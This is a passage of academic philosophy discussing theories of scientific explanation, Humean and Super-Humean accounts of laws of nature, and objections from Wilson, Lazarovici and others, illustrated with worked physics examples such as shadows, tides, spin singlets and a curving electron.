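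In clear cases like gold and uranium, the best system distinguishes laws from accidental regularities well enough for covering-law explanation. But it does so by a statement's place in a system, and someone might think the real difference is that something *stops* people from building the uranium sphere. A Humean can describe what would happen to the uranium in as much detail as a physicist can, but cannot say that the laws themselves stop anyone.

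### The flagpole and its shadow

A flagpole ten metres high stands on level ground with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole's shadow is 10/tan 30° ≈ 17.3 metres long. This derivation meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions and seems to be a good explanation of the shadow's length.

We can also run the calculation backwards. The shadow is 17.3 metres long and the sun is at 30 degrees, so the pole is 17.3 × tan 30°, or ten, metres high. This argument also meets the four conditions, but the shadow does not explain the height of the pole. The pole is ten metres high because somebody made it that way. Philosophers usually credit the example to Sylvain Bromberger, who raised problems of this kind in the 1960s. Dorst counts the model's failure to handle such asymmetries among its main problems.

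Hempel discussed the similar case of a pendulum. One 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds to complete a full swing, by the law *T* = 2π√(*l*/*g*), where *l* is its length. Most people would say that the length explains the period and not the reverse. Hempel suggested that this is because we can change the length at will and thereby control the period. But he objected that we can also change the period at will, by changing the length. He concluded that in such cases common sense gives no clear grounds for deciding whether a derivation from a law is an explanation.

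He gave up too soon. If we take the pendulum to the moon, where gravity is weaker, its period rises to about five seconds without any change in its length. But if we keep it in one place, we cannot change its length without changing its period. Similarly, sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow by about three and a half metres, but the shadow lengthens towards evening without any change in the pole.

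Causal accounts of explanation build on this difference. In the philosopher James Woodward's version, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, provided the change doesn't affect the second by some other route. An explanation of an event then has to cite its causes as well as entail it. The pole blocks sunlight that would otherwise have reached the ground a fraction of a microsecond later, so the pole is a cause of the shadow and not the reverse.

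A Humean can accept that there are causes. Hempel held that saying a dropped cigarette caused a haystack to burn implies that some law connects fires with cigarettes dropped in circumstances of that kind, even if nobody can state the law fully. He compared a causal claim whose law is unknown to a note saying that treasure is buried somewhere. On this view, causation depends on regularities, as Humeans think.

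The regularities of fundamental physics do not favour one direction in time. In classical mechanics, the laws and the complete state of the world at any one time entail its state at every other time, earlier or later. A stone that lands at 19.8 metres per second after falling freely for 2.02 seconds must have started from rest at a height of twenty metres. This backward derivation is as good as the forward one, but the landing does not explain the height of the bridge. Esfeld relies on this symmetry when he writes about free will. He argues that nobody thinks laws bring about the past, so the fact that they also entail the future is no reason to think they bring about the future. This is a good argument, but it means that his laws alone do not determine which way an explanation runs.

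A Super-Humean has to find the direction of causation in the pattern of events. David Lewis pointed out that an event usually leaves many separate traces afterwards and few or none before. A stone that falls into a pond leaves ripples, a splash on the bank and a memory in anyone watching. Esfeld can appeal to this asymmetry without adding anything to his particles and distances, because it is a fact about how things are arranged. He would then have to accept that causes have a direction only where there are enough particles to leave traces, so two particles alone in a universe would have no causal direction between them. Some believers in governing laws avoid this by saying that laws produce later states from earlier ones. Chen's laws, which limit what the whole of space and time can contain, do not provide a direction in that way.

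Adding causes to the model would not explain the most fundamental law, however. The English philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in the London Review of Books that there could not be a causal explanation of why the laws of nature are as they are. This follows on Hempel's view of causation. If something caused the most fundamental law to hold, a further law would have to connect that cause with its effect, so the original law would not be the most fundamental.

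## Explaining by unification, and what it leaves unexplained

Newton's laws explain Kepler's, but a statement that merely combines Kepler's laws with Boyle's does not, and Hempel and Oppenheim had no general way to say why. The American philosopher Michael Friedman (1974) suggested in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that Newton's laws explain Kepler's because they reduce the number of facts we have to take for granted, which the combined statement does not do.

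Friedman asked how an explanation makes the world easier to understand. Hempel's answer was that it shows we could have expected the event if we had known the laws and conditions in advance. But a falling barometer gives us good reason to expect a storm without helping us understand storms. Other philosophers thought that explanations relate strange things to familiar ones, but physicists often do the reverse, as when they explain the reflection of light by the behaviour of electromagnetic waves. People can also be familiar with something, such as a refrigerator, without understanding how it works.

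### Fewer facts to accept

Friedman proposed that science increases understanding by "reducing the total number of independent phenomena that we have to accept", where "phenomena" means regularities. Newton's theory, for example, covers three regularities that people before him had to accept separately: falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, planets obey Kepler's laws, and the sea rises and falls about twice a day.

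The tides come from differences in the moon's pull. The moon attracts the near side of the earth more strongly than the centre, and the centre more strongly than the far side. This stretches the oceans into two bulges, one facing the moon and one on the opposite side, and the turning earth carries most coasts through both in just under 25 hours. The difference in acceleration between the near side and the centre is approximately

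2*GMR*/*d*³,

where *M* is the moon's mass, *d* its distance and *R* the earth's radius. This comes to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second squared. The same formula gives about 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the sun. The sun pulls on the earth about 180 times as strongly as the moon does, but it raises smaller tides because the difference in pull shrinks with the cube of the distance. At new and full moon the two effects add up, which is why the tides are largest then. (The shapes of coasts and sea floors also affect how high the water rises in a particular harbour.)

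Someone who accepts Newton's theory and knows the relevant masses and distances does not have to accept the tides, Kepler's laws and the fall of stones as further facts. Friedman thought a single derivation would achieve little. If physicists could derive only Boyle's law from the mechanics of molecules, they would merely have replaced one brute fact with another. But the same mechanics also yields the rates at which gases diffuse, the amounts of heat needed to warm them, and the orbits of planets. Friedman therefore held that understanding is global, in that it concerns how many regularities in our whole picture of the world we must still accept without deriving them from others. Those regularities may be as strange as the ones in quantum mechanics.

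### How many laws make one law?

We can say that the number of laws has gone down only if we can count them. Friedman saw that this is hard, because anyone can join three laws with "and" and call the result one law. Replying that the result is really three laws does not help, because we can also split up any law. Newton's theory, for instance, is equivalent to "Kepler's laws are true" together with "If Kepler's laws are true, so is Newton's theory."

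Friedman responded by counting only parts that people have separate grounds for accepting. Astronomers had evidence for Kepler's laws that was not evidence for Boyle's law, so the long sentence joining them counts as more than one law. But our only reason to believe "If Kepler's laws are true, so is Newton's theory" may be that we already believe Newton's theory, so splitting the theory into Kepler's laws and this conditional does not count. Roughly, on his definition, a law explains its consequences if it cannot be split into separately acceptable parts and has at least two consequences that can be accepted independently of it and of each other.

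The philosopher Philip Kitcher found in 1976 that Friedman's definition excludes some real explanations. Roche and Sober recount his counterexample in *Explanation = unification*. The gas law and the law of conservation of energy together explain how a gas cools when it expands without taking in heat, as rising air does. Physicists have separate evidence for the two laws, so under the definition their combination cannot explain anything.

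Roche and Sober think this refutes the definition, but that Friedman can repair it by requiring every term in the premises to matter to the derivation. We could replace Boyle's law in the long sentence with any other statement and still derive Kepler's laws, so the long sentence explains nothing. The derivation for the expanding gas, however, needs both laws.

### Patterns of argument

Kitcher preferred to count ways of deriving things. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Kitcher defines an argument pattern as an argument with some of its words replaced by letters, together with instructions for filling in the letters and a note of which lines are premises and which follow from them. One of his examples comes from the chemistry of John Dalton:

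1. A compound of *X* and *Y* has the formula *X*ₚ*Y*ᵩ.
2. The atomic weight of *X* is *x* and that of *Y* is *y*.
3. Therefore the compound contains *X* and *Y* in the weight ratio *px* : *qy*. (Here *p* and *q* are the numbers of atoms in the formula.)

Water has two hydrogen atoms of weight 1 for each oxygen atom of weight 16, so the ratio of hydrogen to oxygen by weight is 2 : 16, or 1 : 8. For carbon dioxide, the ratio of carbon to oxygen is 12 : 32, or 3 : 8. Chemists later derived the formulas of these compounds from rules about how many bonds each kind of atom forms, and then derived those rules from the arrangement of electrons in atoms. At each step, they derived something they had previously assumed.

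Derivations of the motions of falling stones, planets and tides follow the same pattern. We put in the masses and distances, work out the forces, and divide by the masses to get the accelerations. According to Kitcher, a scientific community should accept as explanations the derivations that together yield the most conclusions from the fewest patterns.

Someone could cheat by using the pattern "*A*, therefore *A*", which derives every truth from itself. Kitcher therefore adds that patterns should be stringent, meaning that they place demanding conditions on the arguments that fit them. Any sentence can be substituted for *A*, so this pattern has little stringency. But a pattern that fits only one argument is too strict to unify anything. Kitcher has no formula for weighing stringency against the number of patterns and the number of conclusions, and he allows that some possible sets of beliefs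 might have no single best systematisation.

This is very close to Lewis's competition between systems, which balances simplicity against information. Kitcher suggests that we reverse Hempel's account and define the laws a community accepts as the universal premises in its explanatory derivations. A Humean can then use one competition to decide both what the laws are and what they explain. But Lewis looks for simple axioms, whereas Kitcher thinks a science such as genetics can unify its subject with a few patterns of argument and no grand laws.

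Kitcher also hoped to show why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. We can already derive the heights of objects from how people made them or how they grew, even for objects in the dark. Deriving heights from shadows as well would add a pattern of derivation but no new conclusions. Barnes (1992) argues that unifying power alone cannot give explanation its direction. In mechanics, for example, derivations work both forwards and backwards in time and yield as many conclusions either way. So unification does not give Esfeld the direction that his laws lack.

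### The regularity that remains

Esfeld's claim fits well with this view of explanation. If progress means having fewer brute facts, physicists can make enormous progress without eliminating all of them. Friedman says that whatever explains everything else is "simply a brute fact", and that this does not make it any worse at explaining. If physicists eventually derived every known regularity from one law about how particles move, they would have one unexplained regularity instead of thousands, and getting to zero would require a derivation without premises.

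But believers in governing laws, such as Chen, would have the same number of unexplained laws, so counting them does not settle whether the last law governs the motion or only describes it. Friedman also held that all phenomena, including every regularity, need explanation equally, although we cannot explain them all at once.

Summarising something briefly is also different from explaining why it *can* be summarised briefly. A railway timetable might list trains at 5, 25 and 45 minutes past each hour from six in the morning until midnight, which covers 54 departures in one line. One line is enough because the trains run regularly, and they run regularly because somebody planned them that way. Similarly, physicists can describe the motion of particles in short equations because the particles move in regular ways. If they moved haphazardly, the best system would be little better than a list.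 Bhogal's survey *Humeanism about Laws of Nature* raises this problem from the Humean side. Even if *F* = *ma* belongs to the best summary of what happens, it is hard to see how knowing this would help us understand why events are regular.

Physicists can use the most unifying law to explain other things, but unification gives them no way to explain the law itself. The law's place in the system does explain why it is a *law*, since for a Humean that is what being a law consists in. But it does not explain why bodies attract one another, because the usefulness of an axiom about attraction does not make them do so. Within the system, the law is only ever a premise, so it can be derived only from itself. Kitcher's stringency condition rules out such a derivation. Friedman's definition does too, because nobody can have grounds for accepting a law independently of that same law.

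### Bhogal's two aims

Believers in governing laws think we cite a law to identify what made an event happen. Humeans think laws don't make anything happen, so they need another reason to cite them. In *Nomothetic Explanation and Humeanism about Laws of Nature*, Bhogal answers that explanation by laws, which he calls nomothetic explanation, aims to unify. When we explain a particle's momentum by a collision and the laws of collisions, we no longer have to accept each such change of momentum separately. Metaphysical explanation instead aims to show what depends on what. For example, we might say that a table exists because there are atoms arranged in the shape of a table.

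Bhogal uses this to defend Humeans against the charge of circularity. If the motion of particles makes the laws what they are, the laws seem unable to explain that motion in turn. Loewer replied that the motion explains the laws in a different sense from that in which the laws explain the motion, and the philosopher Marc Lange objected that the two kinds of explanation can combine. Bhogal accepts that they sometimes do, as when we explain why a room is at 71 degrees. The laws and the state of the air ten minutes ago explain how much energy the particles have now, and that energy explains the temperature because the temperature consists in it. Combining the two kinds of explanation helps to unify, because it brings temperature under the same laws as the rest of mechanics.

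Suppose we explain the fall of a stone by the law of gravitation, and then explain the law by the whole history of the universe. Combining the two steps would explain one fall by an immense number of separate facts, including the fall itself. This is the opposite of unification, so Bhogal concludes that the second step does not belong in explanation by laws.

On this account, the most basic law is at the "end point of unification", because there is no wider pattern to fit it into. Its metaphysical explanation is the motion it summarises, but this shows what the law consists in, not why the motion has that pattern. This is almost exactly what Esfeld needs. In his survey, Bhogal suggests that this account might even show why a Humean may leave the widest patterns unexplained, though he admits that unificationist accounts of explanation are still rather impressionistic.

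However, Bhogal's account covers only explanations that involve laws, and he allows that there may be other scientific explanations, such as purely causal ones. Esfeld has to exclude those as well to conclude that *science* cannot explain the final pattern. Roche and Sober give a reason to doubt that all explanation unifies. The correct explanation of why a rose and a fire hydrant are both red cites separate causes, so it leaves the two facts as unconnected as before. They accept that unification might still be the right account of how laws explain other laws. If it is, it applies to the final law, but Esfeld would still need a separate argument that only a law could explain a law.

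### The oldest solution

Kovacs, in *The oldest solution to the circularity problem for Humeanism about the laws*, rejects the assumption that a Humean must explain laws by their instances. The first of his two arguments relies on unification. Good explanations derive a lot from a little, but explaining "All bodies attract one another" by listing every pair of bodies does the reverse. Bhogal would reply that this standard applies only to scientific explanation. Kovacs sees no good reason for a Humean to limit it this way, and he applies it to metaphysical explanation too.

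His second argument is that a list of pairs of bodies that attract one another, however long, does not entail the law that all pairs do, because there could have been a further pair that did not. We could add that the list is complete, but that is another general statement that we would have to explain. It would also bring irrelevant facts into the explanation. For example, every chloride ion would have a certain property partly because Kovacs's laptop is not a chloride ion.

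Kovacs suggests that the general truths among the axioms of the best system are fundamental, so nothing explains them. He calls this the oldest solution because he finds it in Lewis's original account, which came before the objection. In his reading, Lewis was defining what it is for a general truth to be a law, not saying what makes that truth true. If Kovacs is right, the final law would be a brute fact, without even the metaphysical explanation that Bhogal gives it.

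Esfeld would find it hard to adopt this solution. He could say that the motion of particles fixes only *which* general truths are laws. But Newton's law of gravitation is about masses, which Esfeld derives from the motion, so the law cannot be more basic than the motion. Lewis did not have this problem, because he could count mass among the basic properties of things. Bhogal also doubts whether a view on which events do not explain the laws would satisfy people with Humean inclinations.

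### Does explanation depend on us?

Explanation by unification does not depend on our interests in the simple way that critics claim. Newton's theory covers both tides and orbits, whatever a harbour master or an astronomer cares about. Friedman pointed out that rational belief is also psychological, yet whether the evidence supports a belief is not a matter of taste. Bhogal likewise treats explanation as a relation between facts that does not in general depend on us.

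It is harder to say what this relation is. Roche and Sober object that Friedman's definition makes explanation depend on the evidence people happen to have. One student might observe the tides and the planets and then learn Newton's theory. Another might have evidence for the theory only from laboratory experiments, and work out the tides and orbits from it. On Friedman's definition, the theory explains the tides for the first student but not for the second, who has no separate grounds for believing that they occur. But surely the tides have the same explanation for both students.

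Counting all the evidence that anyone *could* have would not fix this. Roche and Sober show that no law would then explain anything. "All pairs of bodies attract" is equivalent to "All pairs that include a metal body attract" together with "All other pairs attract", and somebody could have evidence for either half without the other. Every law can be split in a similar way, so none would count as one law. This does not refute Bhogal, who borrows Friedman's idea without his definition. But Bhogal needs a way to count phenomena that does not depend on us, and he leaves open how to count them.

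In correspondence with the philosopher Wesley Salmon, quoted by Roche and Sober, Friedman wrote that if we have tested the parts of a generalisation directly, the whole is "just a summary of what we already know" and does not explain them. This makes the Humean position more awkward. Physicists have tested very little of the universe, so for them a law is much more than such a summary. But someone who knew the entire history of every particle would already know all the instances, so by Friedman's standard a Humean law would explain nothing to her. A governing law could still explain to her why the instances occurred. This suggests that unification is valuable partly because we know so little.

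Kitcher makes explanation less independent of us than Bhogal does. Lewis had asked him what would happen if the world were not unified. The real causes might be messy, and someone determined to unify them would leave some out. Kitcher replied that there are no causal truths independent of our search for order. On his view, the correct explanations are the ones scientists would have if they kept rationally improving their theories forever. *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* (2008) argues that this reply fails. Esfeld could accept Kitcher's reply and still hold that the particles move as they do whatever anyone thinks. But then the claim that science has no answer would be partly about what ideal scientists would count as an answer.

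Kovacs's argument from logic does not depend on anyone's interests, but his suggestion that the best system determines which general truths are fundamental may. Different standards of simplicity might then change which facts have an explanation at all, whereas for Lewis they might have changed only which truths deserve to be called laws. Kovacs mentions that Humeans have other options, and the problem would not arise if one system were best by any reasonable standard.

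## Explanations in physics that particle motion may not supply

Salt dissolves in water, and chemists explain why in terms of electric charge. A salt crystal is a lattice of positive sodium ions and negative chloride ions, which hold one another in place. A water molecule is slightly negative at its oxygen end and slightly positive at its hydrogen end. Water molecules surround an ion, with their oppositely charged ends facing it, and pull it out of the lattice. The water then weakens the attraction between the freed ions by a factor of about eighty, so they drift apart.

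This explanation unifies different phenomena, since the same few laws about charge also cover lightning and magnets. But in Esfeld's world, the only basic facts are about particles and the changing distances between them. In *Super-Humeanism*, a review of a book by Esfeld and the mathematician Dirk-André Deckert, Alastair Wilson (2018) objects that physics loses much of its explanatory power in such a world.

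### Charge at the fundamental level

An explanation has to cite something that is the case. "The bridge fell because of the earthquake" explains nothing if there was no earthquake. Wilson applies this to charge. If it is not among the fundamental facts that electrons are charged, then at the fundamental level their charge cannot explain anything. All explanations at that level would have to derive facts about distances from other facts about distances. Wilson finds this implausible for salt, and also for the repulsion between like charges, since any explanation of that must at least mention charge. (The review has "attract", which is a slip.)

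Esfeld and Deckert, in *Authors' Response*, reply that charge is real although it is not basic. The characteristic motion of electrons makes it true that they have negative charge, so the chemist's explanation does cite a fact. They add that one could in principle give a full account of the salt in terms of particles and distances alone, but it would be inconvenient because it would not pick out the important patterns.

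Wilson's argument depends heavily on the words "at the fundamental level", because otherwise Esfeld can agree that electrons are charged. But the same words make the argument threaten explanations that nobody wants to give up. For example, ice melts because the room is warm, although no single molecule has a temperature.

The comparison with temperature only partly favours Esfeld. Physicists can replace the room's temperature with the energies of its molecules and still explain the melting, often in more detail. But if Esfeld replaces charge with what he thinks it consists in, he gets a history of particle motion. That history includes the salt dissolving and so cannot explain it, which means the explanation has to use charge as a summary of the history.

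Physicists can explain why like charges repel. In quantum field theory, a force carried by particles of spin 1, such as photons, has this effect, whereas a force carried by particles of spin 2 would make masses attract. This explanation seems to appeal to something beyond patterns of motion. But Wilson (2020), in *Review of Esfeld / Deckert (2018)*, notes that Esfeld and Deckert's version of the theory contains no photons, only distinctive patterns in the motion of particles such as electrons. For Esfeld and Deckert, the derivation leads from a wider pattern to a narrower one, like the derivation of Kepler's laws from Newton's.

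### States that a theory leaves out

Wilson's better examples concern a theory's state space, the range of states it allows. A bead on a wire ring can be anywhere on the ring but never at its centre, because the wire holds it. In quantum mechanics, some states are ruled out even though nothing like the wire constrains the particles.

Take two electrons. A measurement of an electron's spin along any axis has only two possible results, up and down. If ↑↓ stands for the first electron being up and the second down along a vertical axis, the general spin state of the pair is

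*a*↑↑ + *b*↑↓ + *c*↓↑ + *d*↓↓,

and the squared sizes of the four numbers give the probabilities of the four pairs of results. Quantum mechanics allows two electrons only those states that change sign when the electrons swap roles.

Suppose both electrons are in the same orbital, as in a helium atom in its lowest state. Swapping them makes no difference to the spatial part of the state, so the spin part has to change sign. The swap turns ↑↓ into ↓↑ and leaves ↑↑ and ↓↓ alone. Therefore *a* = −*a*, *d* = −*d* and *c* = −*b*, which makes *a* and *d* zero. Only one spin state is left, the singlet:

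(↑↓ − ↓↑)/√2.

The two electrons can't have the same spin in the same orbital because the theory has no such state, not because a force prevents it. This is an instance of the Pauli exclusion principle, that no two electrons can be in the same quantum state. A lithium atom has three electrons, and the third has to go into a higher orbital because the lowest is full. That is why removing an electron from lithium takes only 5.4 electronvolts, while removing one from helium takes 24.6. Sodium gives up an electron easily for the same reason, so the principle also helps explain why salt contains sodium ions. Wilson's other cases include the chemical properties of benzene and neutron stars' resistance to collapse.

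In the singlet state, the probability of finding both electrons up is *a*², which is zero, and likewise for both down. The results are therefore always opposite. This holds for any axis, as long as both electrons are measured along the same one. For a tilted axis, the new up state is α↑ + β↓ and the new down state is −β↑ + α↓, with α² + β² = 1. When we multiply out "new up, new down" minus "new down, new up", the ↑↑ and ↓↓ terms cancel, leaving ↑↓ − ↓↑. Each electron still gives up or down with equal probability.

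Wilson says that the state space itself explains these opposite results, but that is not quite right for electrons that have moved far apart. In that case the sign rule also allows other spin states, the triplet states, such as ↑↑. Bigaj and Vassallo (2020), in *How Humean is Bohumianism?*, point out that for a triplet state there is an axis along which both results must be the same. So the results are opposite because the pair is in the singlet state, and something about how the pair formed has to explain why it is in that state. The exclusion principle is a clearer case of explanation by state space alone.

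### The exclusion as one more regularity

For Esfeld, a possible state of the world is an arrangement of particles that obeys the rules for distances, and those rules do not involve quantum states. They allow a world in which all three electrons of every lithium atom stay as close to the nucleus as helium's two. They also allow a world in which the two detectors for a singlet pair sometimes both record "up", since a detector's reading is an arrangement of particles. Esfeld therefore cannot say that the nature of electrons excludes these worlds, only that particles never in fact move that way, which makes the exclusion principle a regularity like any other.

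Esfeld and Deckert accept that their ontology hardly restricts how particles can be arranged, and that the important restrictions come from the dynamical structure. But they deny that physicists have to treat the state space as fundamental to use it in explanations. If we take the patterns of motion for granted, we can use the state space to work out what can and cannot happen. They would derive lithium's ionization energy of 5.4 electronvolts from the same equations that Wilson uses.

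Wilson's explanation also starts from something unexplained. In elementary quantum mechanics, the sign rule is a postulate. Wolfgang Pauli derived it in 1940 from relativity and some general assumptions about fields, but one can still ask why those hold. Even so, Wilson would say that an explanation based on the nature of the system is deeper than one based on an unexplained restriction on a larger set of possibilities.

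Esfeld cannot easily dismiss the idea that facts about which states exist can limit how things move, because he uses it himself. In his account, three lone particles never form an isosceles triangle because no such state exists, not because anything pushes them out of it. Wilson calls the exclusion of symmetrical universes "rather ad hoc". Esfeld could answer that this exclusion, unlike the sign rule, follows from what makes particles distinct, but he has still accepted the general idea. In 2025 he denied that his view rests on a principle that particles can be freely rearranged, but the constraint he added does not keep lithium's third electron out of the lowest orbital.

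Lyon and Colyvan (2007), whom Wilson cites, argue in *The Explanatory Power of Phase Spaces* that some explanations can be given only in terms of a phase space, an abstract space in which each point gives the positions and momenta of all the particles. In *Dynamical Systems Theory and Explanatory Indispensability*, Saatsi (2017) denies that this is a reason to believe in mathematical objects. He appeals to the modal character of such explanations, meaning what they imply about possibility and necessity. Esfeld can agree that phase spaces are not things, but Wilson's complaint is about missing limits on what is possible, and Saatsi's argument does little to help Esfeld answer that.

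### Quantum theory as a theory of motion

To find the quantum state in the motion of particles, Esfeld needs a version of quantum mechanics in which particles have definite paths. Textbook quantum mechanics has none, so he uses Bohmian mechanics, named after the physicist David Bohm. In this theory, particles always have positions, and a wave function Ψ for the whole universe determines how they move. Ψ changes according to the usual Schrödinger equation. If we leave out spin, the velocity of particle *k* is

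**v**ₖ = (ħ/*m*ₖ) Im(∇ₖΨ/Ψ),

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, *m*ₖ is the particle's mass, ∇ₖΨ measures how Ψ varies with that particle's position, and Im picks out the imaginary part. The value depends on where all the other particles are at that moment, however distant. Bigaj and Vassallo note that the theory matches all the predictions of standard quantum mechanics.

Spin results are then explained by where particles go. In a typical measurement, a magnet splits an electron's wave into an upper and a lower part, and the electron travels with one of them. If the two results are equally likely and the wave is symmetrical, an electron that starts in the upper half ends up in the upper part. If we reverse the magnet, the same electron still goes up, but going up now counts as "spin down", so the result does not reveal a spin the electron already had. With a singlet pair, once the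 first electron has gone the way that counts as up, only the ↑↓ part of the wave still guides the second electron, so its result is down.

All this is compatible with the wave function being real and pushing the particles about, but Esfeld treats it like mass, as part of the best description of the particles' motion. Bigaj and Vassallo point out that, on this view, a universe with only two particles would contain too little motion for a singlet state to be part of its best description. So whether two electrons in a laboratory are in the singlet state depends on how particles move elsewhere, and the explanation of why the electrons' results are opposite is partly about those other particles.

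### Is charge only an instrument?

Wilson thinks Esfeld's treatment of charge and the wave function amounts to "neo-instrumentalism". On this reading, Esfeld treats charge as a mere device for predicting motion, then adds a theory of truth that lets him still say that electrons are charged.

Esfeld's defence borrows a distinction from the philosopher Frank Jackson. If something is missing from a list of what basically exists, one can either deny that it exists or locate it among the things on the list. Water would not be on such a list, but it exists because some arrangements of particles are water. Esfeld locates charge in the motion of particles in the same way. He also thinks that statements about charge are true, and that they concern particles nobody can see, at times when nobody is looking, so his view is not instrumentalism in the usual sense.

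Wilson still has an objection despite the comparison with water. When chemists found that water consists of H₂O, they could explain why it dissolves salt by the molecule's bent shape. Finding that charge consists in a pattern of motion gives us no similar explanation, because the pattern is what we hoped charge would explain. Charge still lets us bring dissolving salt and lightning under the same pattern, and Esfeld and Deckert say that this is how such explanations work. So Esfeld's claim that charge is real makes the chemist's explanation true, but no deeper than unification can make it.

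Even the truth of the explanation requires a best system. Matarese (2020), in *A challenge for Super-Humeanism*, argues that Super-Humeans have no way to choose one. They cannot follow Lewis in favouring systems stated in terms of basic properties, and Matarese finds that the alternatives proposed by other Humeans do not suit their view. If this is right, there is no fact about which particles are charged, and the chemist's explanation fails Wilson's test after all.

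Simpson (2019), in *What's the Matter with Super-Humeanism?*, raises a similar difficulty about time. A particle's present charge, like its mass, depends on the whole history of the universe, but Esfeld and Deckert hold in their book that only the present arrangement of particles exists. Simpson argues that Esfeld must either accept that past and future arrangements also exist, and add facts that put them in order, or give up the claim that his laws are true. The first option seems bearable, since most Humeans already accept that the past and future exist, but it adds to the facts that the view leaves unexplained.

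Matarese (2021), in *Super-Humeanism and physics*, argues that none of the Super-Humeans' strategies has fully closed the gap between their view and physics, although they say that their ontology best explains the evidence of physics. In quantum field theory, for example, physicists describe particles as coming into existence and disappearing, whereas Esfeld and Deckert have a fixed number of permanent particles that only become detectable or undetectable. Andrews (2024), in *Ultimate-Humeanism*, reports Matarese's objection that Esfeld and Deckert have not shown how to translate what physicists say into statements about particle motion.

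### A starving ontology

Dustin Lazarovici (2020) calls Super-Humeanism "a starving ontology" when criticizing its treatment of space in *Typicality as a Way of Reasoning in Physics and Metaphysics*, a thesis that Esfeld supervised. In three dimensions, once we know a fifth particle's distances from three others, its distance from a fourth can usually take only two values, but Esfeld's rules for distances allow a range. For a hundred particles, the distances must satisfy about 4,656 separate equations (the 4,950 distances minus the 294 numbers that fix them). For the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe, Lazarovici puts the number of equations at about 10¹⁶⁰, and they must keep holding as the particles move.

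If particles move in a real three-dimensional space, all these equations follow, but Super-Humeans have to accept them as bare facts. Lazarovici anticipates their reply that nobody can explain why space has three dimensions either, and that "the distances fit into three dimensions" is just a very informative regularity. The answer in the thesis is that every theory has to take something as basic, but Super-Humeans promised to reduce geometry to something simpler and instead replaced a few simple facts with a huge number of complicated ones.

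The figure of 10¹⁶⁰ slightly overstates the difference. Super-Humeans can state the regularity about distances in one sentence and derive every equation from it, just as believers in space can. If we count the assumptions in the derivation, as Friedman would, both sides need the same number. Lazarovici's objection must therefore be that this sentence only states that all the equations hold, whereas a real space would make them hold.

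Lazarovici also objects that the Super-Humean strategy is too easy. Whatever feature physicists put into their best theory, a Super-Humean can say that it is there because particles happen to move in a way that makes it useful. New discoveries in physics would then be unlikely to change the ontology. A Super-Humean could also give the same explanation for any feature, so it tells us little about any particular one.

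### How few particles would do?

Esfeld leaves charge, fields and space out of his ontology partly for parsimony. He and Deckert claim that this ontology is the minimum needed and that adding to it would explain nothing further. Andrews argues that by their own standards they should have kept only the particles in a single human brain.

Andrews estimates that a brain contains roughly 6 × 10²⁵ atoms. All the evidence a person has arrives through the motion of particles in the brain, so one could try to treat everything outside the brain as Esfeld treats charge. "Lamp", "dog" and "planet" would then be useful terms for describing how the brain's particles move. A defender of this view, which Andrews calls Ultimate-Humeanism, could say that dogs are real because they are located in the motion of brain particles. This ontology is smaller than Esfeld's, since it contains only some of his particles.

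The obvious objection is that the brain world makes physics much more complicated. Particles at the edge of the brain would move as if responding to light from lamps that do not exist, and Andrews accepts that describing them would take a huge number of extra laws. Vassallo and colleagues want a simple description as well as a simple ontology, so they have a reason to reject the brain world. Andrews replies that Super-Humeans have already complicated physics to get a smaller ontology, since the simplest account of quantum field theory includes fields. If they may do this, they need a principled reason to stop shrinking the ontology before only the brain is left.

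Andrews does not expect many people to believe in the brain world. The argument is meant to make Super-Humeans choose between accepting that world and admitting that parsimony cannot be their only guide. As one remedy, Andrews suggests requiring an ontology to explain more, though this might bring back some of what Esfeld removed.

In their reply to Wilson, Esfeld and Deckert agree that the correct ontology is the one that gives the best overall explanation. A lamp helps to explain why particles in the brain move as they do, and we can say what a lamp is without mentioning brains. Charge is different, they think, because physicists define it by its effect on the motion it is supposed to explain. This difference is a good reason to keep the lamp and leave out charge, but it has nothing to do with how many things exist. The reason holds only if they are right that treating charge, fields and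 space as basic would explain nothing more.

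## Whether laws made true by events can explain those events

Esfeld and Deckert leave charge out of their ontology because physicists define it by the motion it would have to explain. Opponents of Humeanism raise much the same objection to Humean laws. If the motion of particles makes the laws true, then anyone who explains the motion by the laws seems to be explaining the motion by itself. This is a more basic threat to Esfeld's view than the examples of salt and lithium, because he says that explanation stops at patterns, and if the objection is right, patterns don't explain anything.

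### One electron in a magnetic field

Suppose that an electron moving at ten million metres per second enters a magnetic field at right angles to it, and curves. Physicists explain this by the Lorentz force law, according to which a magnetic field pushes a moving charged particle at right angles to its path. When the particle also moves at right angles to the field, the force is *qvB*, where *q* is the size of its charge, *v* its speed and *B* the strength of the field. A particle of mass *m* needs a force of *mv*²/*r* to move in a circle of radius *r*, so

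*r* = *mv*/(*qB*).

In a field of one thousandth of a tesla, roughly twenty times as strong as the earth's, the electron moves in a circle with a radius of 5.7 centimetres.

Dorst uses an electron like this one to set out the objection. For a Humean, the Lorentz force law is a regularity that takes in every charged particle that ever crosses a magnetic field, including this electron. The argument then goes as follows:

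1. The Lorentz force law is a regularity in how charged particles move.
2. The instances of a regularity help to explain why it holds, so the electron's curving helps to explain the law.
3. The law helps to explain why the electron curved.
4. If A helps to explain B, and B helps to explain C, then A helps to explain C.
5. Therefore, the electron's curving helps to explain why the electron curved.

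These steps adapt a version of the argument by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks and Peter van Elswyk, quoted in *Lawful Humean explanations are not circular* (Duguid 2021). Hardly anyone wants to accept step 5, except perhaps in stories about time travel. Opponents of Humeanism conclude that step 1 is false and that laws are more than regularities. Humeans accept step 1, so they have to find a mistake elsewhere in the argument.

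The philosopher David Armstrong gave an early version of the argument in 1983, which *Transitivity and Humeanism about Laws* (Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski, 2023) quotes at length. Armstrong divided a regularity into its observed and unobserved cases. Someone who uses the whole regularity to explain why the observed particles curve is then citing the fact to be explained, plus a fact about other particles that has no obvious bearing on it. Tim Maudlin wrote more briefly in 2007 that Humean laws are "what they are in virtue of the Mosaic rather than vice versa".

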